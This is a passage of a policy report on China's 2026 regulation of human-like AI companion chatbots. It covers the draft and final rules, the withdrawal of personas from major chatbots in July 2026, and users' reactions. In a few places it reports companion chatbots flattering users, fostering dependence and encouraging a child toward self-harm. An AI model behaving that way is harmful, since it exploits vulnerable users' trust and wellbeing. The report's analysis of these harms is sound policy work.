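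The test also fits awkwardly with Article 11's duty to assess users' emotions. A company that added emotion detection as a safety feature could bring its chatbot under the rules, while a competitor without it might stay outside them. Hong may address some of these problems, since Singer and Sheehan report that he also discusses the test's technical basis, legal logic and potential pitfalls.

Such a test would appeal to companies mainly because it distinguishes between conversations as well as between products. A developer might need consent only before training on emotional conversations, and could keep training on requests for homework help or code by default. That would meet a good part of Chen's objection. Other duties are harder to apply partway through a chat. A provider has to assess a new service at launch and collect an elderly user's emergency contact at registration, before anyone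 has said anything emotional.

董 and 汪 think regulators can identify emotional interaction without so much technical analysis. They would look for four signs: repeated exchanges with the same user, replies shaped by that user's history, emotional responses that go beyond a task, and a main purpose other than completing tasks. A service need not show all four. This approach would cover the virtual girlfriend and exclude the tenant's email. But an official would have to judge a product's main purpose, and companies that sell a general assistant with a warm personality would presumably say its main purpose is completing tasks.

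### The human takeover

Jeremy Daum, the American legal scholar who runs the website China Law Translate, warned that the takeover rule could make a user's crisis worse by suddenly bringing in a stranger. Singer and Sheehan, who relay his objection, thought the instinct behind the rule was understandable.

People may confide in a chatbot because no other person is involved. They might feel betrayed when a company employee joins the conversation, and might close the app. Others might learn that mentioning suicide brings a stranger into the chat and leads to a call to their parents, and so stop mentioning it. The provider would then lose the signal the procedure depends on.

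The draft gives little guidance on how to avoid shocking users when a person takes over from the chatbot. Article 16 requires providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but no article requires them to say when a person has taken its place. The draft also sets no qualifications for that person, who could be a trained counsellor or a customer service worker with a script. A provider could reduce the shock by having the chatbot announce the change first, or by asking whether the user would like to speak to someone. But asking might not satisfy Article 11, which makes the takeover mandatory and does not mention the user's agreement.

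Daum's objection rests on how people are likely to react. Singer and Sheehan's account of it includes no trial that tests this, and Sofi, who favoured human escalation, doesn't offer one either. A stranger joining the conversation could frighten some users and save others. The effect probably depends a good deal on how the person joins and how well trained they are.

Staffing is a separate difficulty. If an app had 20 million monthly users, about the size of Talkie and Xingye together, and one user in 10,000 clearly expressed suicidal intent in a given month, staff would have to take over 2,000 conversations a month, or about 67 a day. (The rate is invented for illustration.) A large company could hire enough people for that. But if its software raised nine false alarms for every real case, staff would have to look at around 670 conversations a day, many of them at night, and decide quickly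 which ones to enter.

For a startup with 5,000 users, the same rate means one case every two months. The startup would still need someone ready to take over at any hour, because nobody can predict when a case will occur. The rule would therefore cost a small company much more per user than a large one. Content management is easier to schedule than responses to suicide crises, yet Singer and Sheehan note that some AI companies had already failed to hire enough staff for it as their user numbers grew exponentially.

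### Assessments, guardians and borrowed models

Critics also complained that companies could not easily tell whether they had met some of their duties. 贾 and 龙 observed that some of the events requiring a security assessment were clear, such as reaching a million registered users, but others were vague, such as a "major change" to the service. They found no exemptions from the assessment.

They gave a small example of how far the content rules might reach. If a companion sends pictures as well as text, someone has to decide whether a colour or object in them has a special meaning that hints at something forbidden. Overall, they concluded that providers' costs might rise, that content would be less free, and that regulators could penalise a company when its AI said the wrong thing or gave bad advice.

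Geopolitechs expressed more concern about the rules on guardians. Chinese privacy law treats data about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's consent to use it, whereas the draft's protections covered everyone under 18. Geopolitechs concluded that a company handling a 16-year-old's data in minor mode would need separate consent from both the teenager and the guardian. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the text, since Article 14 requires the guardian's separate consent only for sharing such data with a third party.

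The stronger part of this criticism concerns deletion. Geopolitechs gives the hypothetical case of a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years and has no other outlet. A parent decides the child is addicted and emails the company to request deletion of the whole chat history. The draft gave the company no way to weigh the teenager's objection, so a rule meant to protect a young person's mental health could cause a painful loss here. Geopolitechs expected startups making companions or AI toys to have particular trouble designing products around these provisions.

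Companies that build on other companies' models also faced uncertainty about who was responsible under the rules. Article 30 of the draft defined a provider as anyone who uses AI to offer a human-like interactive service. 董 and 汪 ask whether this included a developer that supplies only the underlying model. Article 10 suggests it might, because it sets rules for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, which the developer of a small companion app usually leaves to its supplier. If the app developer was responsible, it had to vouch for data it had never seen, but holding the supplier responsible could make it answerable for a product whose purpose it didn't know.

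Dong (董) and Wang (汪) propose dividing the duties according to what each party knows and controls. A supplier would normally be responsible for the legality of its training data and the basic safety of its model. It would have further duties once it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using the model for something dangerous.

### What the critics expected to change

Chen predicted that the final version would differ significantly from the draft, because that had happened with the generative AI measures in 2023. Ding's comparison of the 2023 texts supports this. The April 2023 draft required companies to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final 2023 version required them only to take effective measures to improve those qualities. This requirement is more practical because companies can show an inspector what measures they have taken,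 while none can guarantee that billions of sentences are true.

The TC260 standard that followed changed in the same way. An early version required companies to keep a blacklist of data sources and not to train on anything from them, but later versions dropped the blacklist.

On this basis, Ding expected the CAC to weaken the requirement that training data reflect the core socialist values, because officials would find it very hard to enforce. (He places it in Article 6, but the clause on data is in Article 10.) His reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. The government loses little by keeping a requirement that nobody can enforce precisely, and removing a reference to official values might be politically harder than weakening a requirement for accuracy.

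Singer and Sheehan made their firmest prediction about the consent rule, which they called "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely". They also expected the CAC to compromise on scope, probably using a technical standard. Latham & Watkins report that the final measures did exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as customer service.

### How Chinese companies push back

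Ding used the dispute to argue more broadly that Chinese companies can resist their government. People often ask him about this, and he thinks many China specialists answer wrongly or incoherently. For a compliance manager or policy strategist at a Chinese company, he writes, pushing back is "just part of the job". His first example is the social credit system, for which the government wanted to combine companies' data with credit information on individuals. He cites *Financial Times* reporting that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit scoring scheme. His second example is the softening of the generative AI rules.

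Alibaba and Tencent declined to cooperate with something the state wanted, whereas in the AI case the CAC had formally asked for comments, so a company could object without defying anyone. The 2023 changes fit Ding's account, but comparing the two texts cannot show who persuaded the regulator. It may have been companies, another ministry, or the CAC's own technical staff.

There is little direct evidence of lobbying on the companion draft, and no AI company or trade association appears to have published its submission to the CAC. Public criticism of the draft came from a compliance manager at a securities firm, an analyst writing a newsletter, lawyers who advise technology companies, and academics. Several of them work in or for the industry, so their criticism probably reflects what companies were saying in private. How hard the companies themselves pressed, and on which articles, is unknown.

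## What the final rules of April 2026 kept and dropped

The final measures have 32 articles, the same number as the draft, and cover most of the same subjects, but the CAC and the four other agencies rewrote many of the duties. The table compares the main provisions of the CAC's draft with the final text, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*.

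| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction with a human-like AI (Article 2) | Continuous emotional interaction only (Article 2) |
| Who must obey the prohibitions | Providers and users (Article 7) | Providers (Article 8) |
| Excessive catering to users | No rule | Ban (Article 8) |
| What providers must detect | Emotions and degree of dependence (Article 11) | Safety risks facing users (Article 13) |
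| Clear intention of suicide | Human takeover and a call to a guardian or emergency contact (Article 11) | "Necessary intervention" and the same call (Article 13) |
| Guardian or emergency contact at sign-up | Minors and elderly users (Article 11) | Users in general (Article 12) |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Legal with a guardian's consent (Article 12) | Ban (Article 14) |
| Virtual relatives for elderly users | Ban (Article 13) | No ban |
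| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them (Article 15) | Separate consent for sensitive personal information (Article 16) |
| Two hours of continuous use | Prompt to take a break (Article 17) | Reminder of the time spent (Article 18) |
| Major safety risks | Restrict the user and report to the authorities (Article 23) | Restrict the service (Article 24) |
| Fines | None of its own (Article 29) | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (Article 30) |

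### A narrower definition

Critics had warned that the draft could cover nearly every public chatbot. The final Article 2 adds the word "continuous" and gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, provided they do not involve continuous emotional interaction. 段 and colleagues treat continuity as the dividing line, so that the rules cover long-term companionship but not a single exchange with a customer service bot.

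This helps companies that sell general assistants, but the exclusion applies only where there is no continuous emotional interaction. If a student starts using a study app for homework and ends up confiding in it every night for a term, the company could argue that education is excluded, and a regulator could reply that this use doesn't meet the condition. The measures don't specify how many conversations, or over what period, make an interaction continuous.

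The narrower scope also reduces protection. A Chinese general assistant used for short personal conversations, as ChatGPT was in the study by Shi and colleagues, might now be outside the rules altogether.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules cover foreign companies. 贾 and 龙 thought the draft covered services offered into China from abroad. Latham & Watkins think the final measures are unlikely to, because they don't mention foreign providers as the generative AI measures do. Yet the wording on scope hardly changed between the draft and the final measures, which both apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

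### Catering and manipulation

The ban on "excessively catering to users" is the most important new prohibition for adults. It applies to chatbots that flatter people and agree with whatever they say. The legal scholars Dong and Wang call this behavior a design choice, because the system learns which replies please a user and produces more of them. They cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which suggest that such replies can make people less willing to repair their relationships.

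Sofi had complained about companions that agree with a troubled user for weeks before a crisis filter reacts. The new ban addresses that complaint better than any of the three mechanisms he praised.

The clause can be read in more than one way, though. It mentions excessive catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, and damage to real relationships. The Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa links these into one sequence, in which catering induces dependence and so damages relationships. If that reading is right, a provider breaks the rule only when the damage occurs, and a user who had no friends to begin with would be hard to protect. Article 10 partly fills this gap. It bars providers from making dependence, control of users' psychology or the replacement of social contact a "service objective", and requires no proof of harm.

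The draft had called these "design goals" and required safety measures from the design stage, whereas the final text's requirements start at deployment. This may make little practical difference, since a company must design a safeguard before deploying it, but it is a step back for those who admired the draft as a set of design rules.

The ban on emotional manipulation also became narrower. The draft prohibited manipulation that harmed a user's dignity and mental health, while the final version prohibits manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. A character that made a user feel guilty and miserable for months, without getting them to buy or sign anything, would fit the draft's wording better than the final version's.

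### Core socialist values, and what reaches the state

The core socialist values appear twice in the draft and twice in the final measures, but in different places. The final measures drop the draft's encouragement of applications that fit the values (Article 6) and its call for training data to reflect traditional culture (Article 10). They keep the rule that training data must conform to the values, now in Article 11, and add a ban in Article 8 on generating content that goes against the values.

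The same item in Article 8 now lists subversion, overthrow of the socialist system, separatism, extremism and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. This brings the final text much closer to the general rule on AI content that Baker Botts mistakenly read into the draft. The legal effect is probably small because the 2023 measures already contain such a rule, but those making the speech argument can now cite more of the text.

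Other changes weaken the case for reading the rules as political control. The draft's prohibitions applied to both providing and using a service, while the final ones apply only to providing it, although the 2023 measures still bind users. The changes weaken the surveillance argument more, because providers no longer have to report users who present a "major safety risk". The final Article 24 concerns risky services instead. Providers also have no explicit duty to assess each user's emotions and degree of dependence.

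Companies may, however, hold more contact details. Article 12 requires all users, not only minors and the elderly, to supply necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Provincial cyberspace offices must also share information from companies' safety assessments with other departments, but these assessments mainly describe the service and its users as a group.

### Sofi's three mechanisms

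The final measures kept the two-hour reminder but weakened it. The draft would have told users to pause, whereas the final version only requires a reminder to watch the time. Latham & Watkins and City-Yuwa both interpret it as recurring every two hours. Latham & Watkins' summary limits it to users who show signs of dependence, but in the full translations it applies to everyone. The reminder can be part of the dialogue, so a company could have the character deliver it affectionately, which might not encourage anyone to leave. The final measures dropped the separate requirement for notices at first use and each new login, but providers must still make clear that the user is talking to an AI.

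The final rules dropped the requirement for human takeover entirely. Providers must now take "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding assistance", and Article 13 does not require a person to join the conversation. This removes the shock that Daum worried about and the cost of having staff ready at all hours, but also the only guarantee that a person would read what a suicidal user had written.

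The final rules narrowed the data rule to interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information, a category in Chinese privacy law that includes health, finances and religious belief. "My doctor changed my antidepressants" is sensitive, but "my boss shouted at me today" probably is not. The revision mostly makes an existing requirement of the national standard binding and drops the extension that had alarmed companies.

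In a companion app, the two kinds of message often appear in the same conversation. A company must either sort them reliably or ask for consent to everything, which may be why 段 and colleagues still advised clients that opt-out settings might have to change. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, goes further in *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), a *Legal Daily* interview about companion robots. Zhang argues that any use of personal data for model training needs a separate, prominent notice and the user's consent.

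### Minors and the elderly

The final measures forbid virtual partners, relatives and other "virtual intimate relationships" for everyone under 18, even if their parents consent. Geopolitechs calls this the sharpest red line in the document. Dong and Wang mention a domestic case that helps explain the ban. In June 2025, Chinese media reported that chat apps including Zhumengdao had serious safety problems and had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

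For other human-like services, the rules became looser for teenagers. The draft required a guardian's consent before any minor used an emotional companionship service, but the final measures require it only for children under 14. They also dropped guardians' express power to have a minor's chat history deleted, a power Geopolitechs had criticised.

Under the final rules, elderly users can now have a companion that imitates a relative. The widow in the earlier example could talk to a chatbot modelled on her late husband, and Article 6 encourages companionship for the elderly. If the chatbot had his face, a separate CAC draft on "digital virtual humans", published a week before the final measures, could also matter because, according to 段 and colleagues, it contains rules on the personality interests of the dead.

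### One conversation under both texts

Imagine that a 15-year-old girl talks to a romantic persona for two and a half hours and then writes that she wants to die.

Under the draft, a child's parents must agree to the service, and their contact details must be on file. They can block a character or limit her hours. If they do neither, she sees a prompt to take a break after two hours and can carry on. When she writes that she wants to die, the provider has to decide how serious this is. If there are signs of high risk, the system sends a prepared reply with a way to reach professional help. If she clearly intends suicide, an employee takes over the chat and the company contacts her parents. The company might then also have to restrict her account and report her to the authorities under Article 23.

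Under the final measures, the conversation should never begin. If it does, she most likely registered as an adult and the provider's age check missed her. She gets a reminder of the time after two hours. When she says she wants to die, the system comforts her and encourages her to seek help. If the provider concludes that she clearly intends suicide, it must also offer assistance and contact the person named at registration, who might be a school friend. No employee has to join the chat. If she comes to harm and the provider has broken the rules, it could be fined up to 200,000 yuan.

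Suppose the user is a man of 35. Both texts let him have a virtual girlfriend and talk to her for as long as he likes. Under the draft, an employee would take over after a clear statement of intent, but the company might have nobody to call, because it had to collect emergency contacts only from minors and elderly people. Under the final measures, no employee has to take over, but the company should have a contact, perhaps his sister. She may be able to reach him quickly, but he may have confided in a chatbot so that she wouldn't find out.

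### Fines and app stores

Article 30 now allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan when a provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Latham & Watkins convert the full range to about $1,500 to $30,000. Fines of this size would matter little to a company with millions of users. It would have more to fear from an order to stop the service or from a halt to new registrations, which the final rules also added.

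The draft already gave app stores oversight duties, and Article 25 of the final version keeps them almost unchanged. Geopolitechs nevertheless presents app-store oversight as one of the ways the final version goes further.

### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction during the consultation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chen: the final version would differ significantly | Correct |
| Singer and Sheehan: the CAC would soften or remove the consent rule | Correct; it softened the rule |
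| Singer and Sheehan: the CAC would compromise on scope, probably through a technical standard | Correct about the compromise, which came in Article 2 itself |
| Ding: the CAC would weaken the values requirement for training data | Mostly wrong; only the reference to traditional culture went |
| Geopolitechs: conversations would become almost impossible to obtain for training | Untested, because the rule changed |
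| Singer and Sheehan: technical standards would make the rules more prescriptive | Open |

The predictions about money and engineering were more accurate than the one about ideology. As Ding expected, the CAC relaxed several duties that were hard to carry out, but it kept the official values. This is consistent with his broader claim that Chinese companies can push back, but does not prove it.

### What scholars and lawyers still found unclear

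Dong and Wang criticise the final measures for imprecision in three areas. They find "emotional interaction" too abstract and would limit the rules to services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship. They would list examples of covered services, such as AI pets, virtual idols and non-medical counselling bots, and exclude game characters that talk only about the game. Part of this criticism fits the draft better than the final measures, because Article 2 now excludes most of the functional services they worry about.

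Dong and Wang's objection about providers is stronger, because the final measures deleted the draft's definition of a provider and left the position of model suppliers as unclear as before. They would add separate definitions for companies that serve users directly and for those that supply models, interfaces or data processing.

They also object that the measures identify vulnerable people by age alone. A 40-year-old with severe depression gets only the general protections, although under China's Civil Code a person's legal capacity depends on mental condition as well as age. They recommend that providers assess risk before a user opens an immersive feature such as a customised partner. The assessment would be modelled on the checks that financial firms make before selling risky products. Providers would use questionnaires and behavioural signs, repeat the assessment over time and let users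 appeal to a human reviewer.

This would find some people the current rules miss, but companies would have to collect psychiatric information from users who may just want someone to talk to. Dong and Wang acknowledge the privacy problem and would bar companies from using the results for profiling or pricing. They write that a designated contact person should not restrict anyone's use of a service, yet their proposed clause requires the contact person's consent before a user with mental health problems can have a companion.

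Xin Yanyan of Fudan University thinks turning the rules' principles into auditable product designs is a more basic task. This is largely a matter for technical standards.

### The missing standard

TC260 had called for submissions for an accompanying standard by February 2026, but the measures took effect in July without one. The day they took effect, Economic Information Daily quoted Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who listed supporting standards among the work still to be done. His view carries some weight because the institute is TC260's secretariat, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026).

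Ma Yufei (2026), a legal researcher at Renmin University, writes in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* that human-like services still had no integrated standard in late November. Separate standards cover emotion recognition, data security and recommendation algorithms, and the only mandatory standard in the field covers labelling AI-generated content. Companies may choose whether to follow recommended standards, but courts often use them as a guide to how careful a company should have been.

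The delay is not unusual, since the standard for the 2023 measures came about six months after they took effect. But this standard is harder to write because, as Ma points out, there is no accepted way to measure excessive catering. Hours of use, messages per day, the share of emotional words and use at night are indirect signs. Someone who works night shifts and chats at 3 a.m. would look much like someone who can't sleep without the chatbot. Ma expects standards to require procedures such as time reminders and night-time limits instead, which inspectors can check without deciding whether a chatbot flatters people too much.

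### Stronger for children, weaker for adults

By the earlier count, seven of the draft's articles were mainly about emotions or relationships. The final measures have six (Articles 10, 13–15, 18 and 19), and the number fell only because one article now contains both kinds of reminder. The final measures therefore keep the emphasis on emotional safety but change who benefits from it.

Children gained more protection than they lost, because the ban on virtual partners depends on age checks rather than on a parent's judgement or on software that recognises despair. For adults, the revision mostly replaced requirements with prohibitions. The new prohibition on catering to users is broader than anything in the draft, and the right to leave a conversation without obstruction now covers every service under the rules. But companies no longer have to measure dependence, suggest breaks or provide a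 person in a crisis.

The safety assessment has the same weakness. The draft's version included the duties on dependence, but the final list leaves out dependence among adults. It names extreme situations, hours of use, and protections for minors and the elderly. Article 18 requires a warning when a provider "discovers" signs of overdependence, so companies have little reason to look hard for them.

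Some Chinese scholars want to restore part of what the revision removed. In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, Cui Jingzi (2026) of the Beijing Institute of Technology uses almost the same term as Winston Ma, an "emotional safety interest" (情感安全利益). Cui defines it as a user's interest in staying mentally and physically healthy, and in keeping control of their own life, while interacting with a human-like AI over time. To protect this interest, Cui would have providers monitor each user's risk throughout the relationship and respond in graded steps, with human review to correct mistakes. Cui would also limit the information providers collect for this purpose, but the proposal would still bring back much of the monitoring that made the draft look like surveillance.

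## What happened when the rules took effect in July 2026

The final measures allow adults to have virtual partners, but many adults lost theirs in July 2026. Three of China's biggest technology companies decided to stop offering user-created personas in their main chatbots. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Most dedicated companion apps kept running, including one owned by ByteDance.

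### Withdrawals from the large chatbots

According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), users chose a persona's identity, tone and areas of expertise, and each persona kept its own conversation history. On Doubao, users could also clone a voice for a persona. People used these tools to make romantic partners, characters from television dramas and replicas of dead relatives.

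Just Security estimates that China's two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, had roughly 345 million and about 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Those figures include people who used the apps only for tasks such as homework or finding recipes. Just Security writes that millions of people had built relationships with personas, but doesn't give a more exact number.

Doubao announced the closure on the evening of 3 July, twelve days in advance. It attributed the closure to "adjustments to product functions" in a notice that the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily reported the next day. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how users reacted, compares what the three companies announced about old conversations.

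| Chatbot | Personas ended | Old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Users had to save them beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 15 July | Users had to save them beforehand |

(One Qwen notice gave 10 July for some personas. The researchers could not tell whether Alibaba had changed its schedule or planned two stages.)

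Doubao directed its users to Maoxiang, ByteDance's role-playing app. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) says they had three months to migrate their data there. But the notice itself seems to have promised only that users could view and save their old conversations and create new personas on Maoxiang. Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* says users could not transfer existing chat memories and compares the move to starting a new relationship.

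### The companion apps

Maoxiang and MiniMax's companion app Xingye continued to serve adults but restricted minors. According to a Beijing Daily investigation that Just Security cites, only four personas remained in Maoxiang's minor mode: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. Xingye asked for a guardian's details and locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

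Adults had to give up some anonymity to use EVE and MoMood, two smaller apps. People's Daily Overseas Edition found in August that both asked them for a name, an identity card number and an emergency contact's telephone number. Sixth Tone reports an influx of people from Doubao and Qwen to several apps.

NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July, though its customer service called this a normal business adjustment. Another small app, EchoMe, had left the app stores after Southern Metropolis Daily tested it in the spring and the local internet regulator told its operator to make corrections. It had still not returned when the newspaper reported on 21 July. By then, a third app, Miaowu Xiao Shouji, had added identity checks, but it still displayed sexualised characters and listed one character's age as 16.

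### What the rules required

No article of the measures bans user-created personas, and the ban on virtual partners and relatives applies only to minors. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba could legally have kept personas for adults if they had met the measures' other requirements, as the companion apps were trying to do.

Zhang Linghan, the law professor who had earlier distinguished the risks of human-like services from those of ordinary AI, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the rules do not cover personas that look things up or draft documents. But such a persona could acquire an emotional memory and gradually turn into a companion, Zhang added, and the platform would then be breaking the rules. Zhang said the big chatbots had too many personas to check one by one, so the companies closed the whole feature to be safe.

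Other people in the industry, none of whom spoke for the three companies, gave the newspaper explanations consistent with Zhang's. One, who works on content safety for AI products, said the companies had withdrawn the personas before finishing the safety assessments they had to redo. Tian Feng, head of an AI research institute, thought Doubao and Qwen faced unlimited responsibility for reviewing what their users created. A compliance researcher described the referral to Maoxiang as a way of isolating risk.

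Under the same rules and on the same day, ByteDance closed personas in Doubao but kept them in Maoxiang, which is the best evidence that the companies had a choice. Maoxiang reportedly already had its own review and anti-addiction systems, so keeping personas there may have been cheaper than building those systems into Doubao. ByteDance may also have wanted to move users to a product that earns more from them. Both motives could have applied, and nothing public shows how much each one mattered.

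Regulators were also pressing the companies through a campaign against misuse of AI, which the CAC had been running since April. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that it had taken down more than 14,000 personas, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. Tencent removed its personas four days later. The timing of Doubao's and Qwen's decisions links them closely to the new measures, but Tencent may have been reacting to the campaign as well.

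The regulators were partly responsible for the short notice. Article 20 requires a provider to announce a closure in advance but sets no minimum period. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy their chat histories, but it took effect only on 15 July, after Yuanbao's personas had shut down and on the same day Qwen's did. It is unclear whether a Qwen user who asked for a copy the next day would have had a right to one.

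### Grief, anger and relief

China Newsweek interviewed several people who lost personas. One of them, Cheng Lu, cried when Doubao's notice appeared on her screen. She had talked to a persona based on a drama character for a year and a half, starting when her family, studies and friendships were all going badly. People she confided in thought she was making a fuss, and she had nobody else to tell.

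Yang Shuming's boyfriend died in a car accident at the end of June. She built a persona of him on Doubao, cloning his voice and entering his personality, family history and their memories together, in the hope that it would help her recover. Its replies were rather formulaic and did not really sound like him, but they were enough for her. Four days after she finished it, she learned that Doubao was closing the feature, and she said she felt she had lost him again.

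Some users had noticed a change months earlier. Since October 2024, Wu Han had been talking to a persona she had designed as a gentle older sister. In April it became colder, and when she asked for a hug it told her she was too young for such things. She guessed that the company had already begun adjusting its product.

Users were also angry about money they had spent. As of 15 July, Beijing News had found 344 complaints about AI personas on a consumer complaints site. The examples it describes concern paid features that had been reduced or removed. One came from a self-described minor who had paid to unlock a companion and could not find anyone at the company to contact. The total includes every kind of complaint about personas, so it does not show how many people were upset by the closures.

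Just Security reports that some parents of young children were relieved. People's Daily Overseas Edition interviewed a mother it called Liu Qin, whose son had started chatting with an AI before school age. He stayed up late to talk to it, lost interest in playing outside and became irritable. When another parent warned him that he was standing at the edge of some steps, he got angry at them for interfering. Liu thought the AI had agreed with him so often that he no longer recognised when people meant well.

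### A study of the withdrawals

Yuan and colleagues examined these reactions more systematically. They collected public posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network popular with young urban users, between 10 April, when the CAC issued the measures, and 10 August. They paired five search terms about the event with eleven about AI companionship and found 4,035 posts with images. A language model running on their own computers picked out 1,556 that seemed relevant. The model was right on 94.5% of a test set of 200 posts that two researchers had also labelled.

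The researchers drew a random sample of 120 of these posts, spread across the weeks before, during and after the closures. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 of the posts were no longer public. They read the remaining 89, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, and sorted them using 21 codes, such as moving a companion to another platform or blaming regulation.

Many users tried to keep their companions. Some left their old accounts untouched in case the company restored them. Others moved the persona's description and chat records to another app, or rebuilt the companion with a model on their own computer. People who knew how to do this shared export tools and instructions with strangers, but one user who was offered such advice replied that they had no computer.

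Users who saved their records often could not bring the companion back. They judged a rebuilt persona by whether it could draw on shared memories and whether its manner felt familiar. One said the new version described events that had never happened between them. Another, whose companion's manner had changed, compared the move to losing a lover a second time. But some found that the transfer worked and the conversation continued naturally.

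Users also argued about whom to blame. One user argued that if the rules had really forced Doubao to act, the more permissive companion apps should have faced stricter treatment too. This user suspected ByteDance of steering customers to Maoxiang and called for a boycott. A commenter replied that the comparison was unfair because Maoxiang had different safeguards and was built for role-play. When some Doubao users proposed flooding Maoxiang with bad reviews, people with companions there objected that this would endanger relationships that had nothing to do with Doubao's decision.

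Some of those who complained did not oppose regulation. Users suggested longer notice, complete exports, read-only access and stronger protection for minors. One would have accepted identity checks or a reasonable charge to keep an existing companion.

The study can't show how common any of these reactions were. People who post about a loss may be more distressed than those who don't, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The sample is also thinnest after the closures, because 14 of the 34 posts chosen from that period had disappeared. Yuan and colleagues also caution that closures coinciding with a regulation do not prove that the regulation caused them, and that users' theories are not reliable evidence of a company's motives.

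### Whether protection did harm

The measures probably contributed to emotional harm for some users. Yuan and colleagues' data don't prove this, but two competitors closed the same feature on the day the rules took effect, which is hard to explain if the rules played no part. The companies chose how and when to close it, but the regulators had given them vague duties and had written little to protect users when a service ended.

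The extent of the harm is unknown. The interviews and posts show distress in July, but none of this evidence measures users' mental health before and after the closures. Some users may have recovered within weeks, or been better off by the autumn.

Chen Zihan, a legal scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave one of the fullest defences of the measures in the newspaper *Legal Daily* on 26 November. Like Winston Ma, Chen sees China's regulation shifting from content to relationships. Chen argues that using a companion app voluntarily does not make a person autonomous, because an app that always responds and approves can weaken someone's ability to manage without it. In Chen's view, the state may then step in to protect that ability, but not to take emotional satisfaction away. For adults, Chen writes, the law relies mainly on reminders and a guaranteed way out and does not force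 anyone to leave, because well-meant protection can go too far.

That describes the text well, but not what happened to Cheng Lu, who had no choice about leaving. If it is an overreach for the state to force separation, Chen's argument gives some reason to worry about rules that lead companies to force it.

People grieve for many things on which they were not unhealthily dependent, and Yang Shuming had used her persona for only a few days. A defender of the closures could also say that the grief proves how dependent people had become, which may be true in some cases. But if all distress counts as proof of dependence, no amount of it could count against the closures.

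The stronger reply is that a painful ending in July could spare people something worse in the long run. 杨 cites a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions can ease loneliness but that long-term use is linked to more anxiety and depression. This reply assumes that companions cause some of that anxiety and depression, but anxious people may also use them for longer. Chen Liang, a law dean whom Xinhua interviewed, expects the rules to turn companies away from maximising engagement and towards healthier products.

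The measures do not give lonely people someone else to talk to. In *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, published in the *South China Morning Post*, Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should explore how to support people who seek comfort from AI. Xin Yanyan, who defends the measures, partly agrees. In the interview that Fudan University republished, Xin attributes young people's use of chatbots to pressure and disappointment in their real relationships, and says that tackling addiction will require real-world support, among other things.

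### The argument for an American rule on dependence

In an August analysis in Just Security, Mollie Feng cites the Chinese measures as a reason for the United States to treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. She argues that a companion designed to create dependence can harm someone without mentioning self-harm or pretending to be human. American state laws mostly address suicide, sexual content and children. Even the newer laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect in January 2027, ban manipulative tactics such as simulated abandonment only when the user is a minor.

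Feng points out that older people are potential customers too. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and in a national survey of Americans aged 50 to 80, a third had felt lonely in the past year. She also cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those found it helpful. These figures show that many people might want a companion, but not that many become dependent on one. The 91.7% figure could equally support leaving the chatbots unregulated.

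She would make dependence a separate category of risk, ideally in federal law, with product design requirements and penalties that apply before harm builds up. So far the federal government has mostly asked questions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess companion chatbots, and nearly a year later it had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

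One of Feng's two caveats about the Chinese example is that the safety assessment has no separate item for emotional dependence. A company could therefore file a complete report without estimating how many of its users are dependent.

She also cautions that compliance was uneven. The largest platforms closed their personas almost overnight, while smaller apps carried on. ByteDance updated Maoxiang's privacy policy on 15 July, but the policy still said only that the app "may" require age verification, and children could register with an adult's identity number. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026) gives an example from late August. Zhou Qi, in her last year of middle school, had three adult accounts and one minor account on a companion app. The minor account offered stories about friendship, while the adult accounts offered mostly romance and had no time limit.

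Feng warns that if people move from the big platforms to small apps that delay compliance, Chinese regulators will go back to looking for harm after it occurs. Her own proposal could have the same effect in the United States, since a broad duty with heavy penalties gives large companies good reason to abandon the product.

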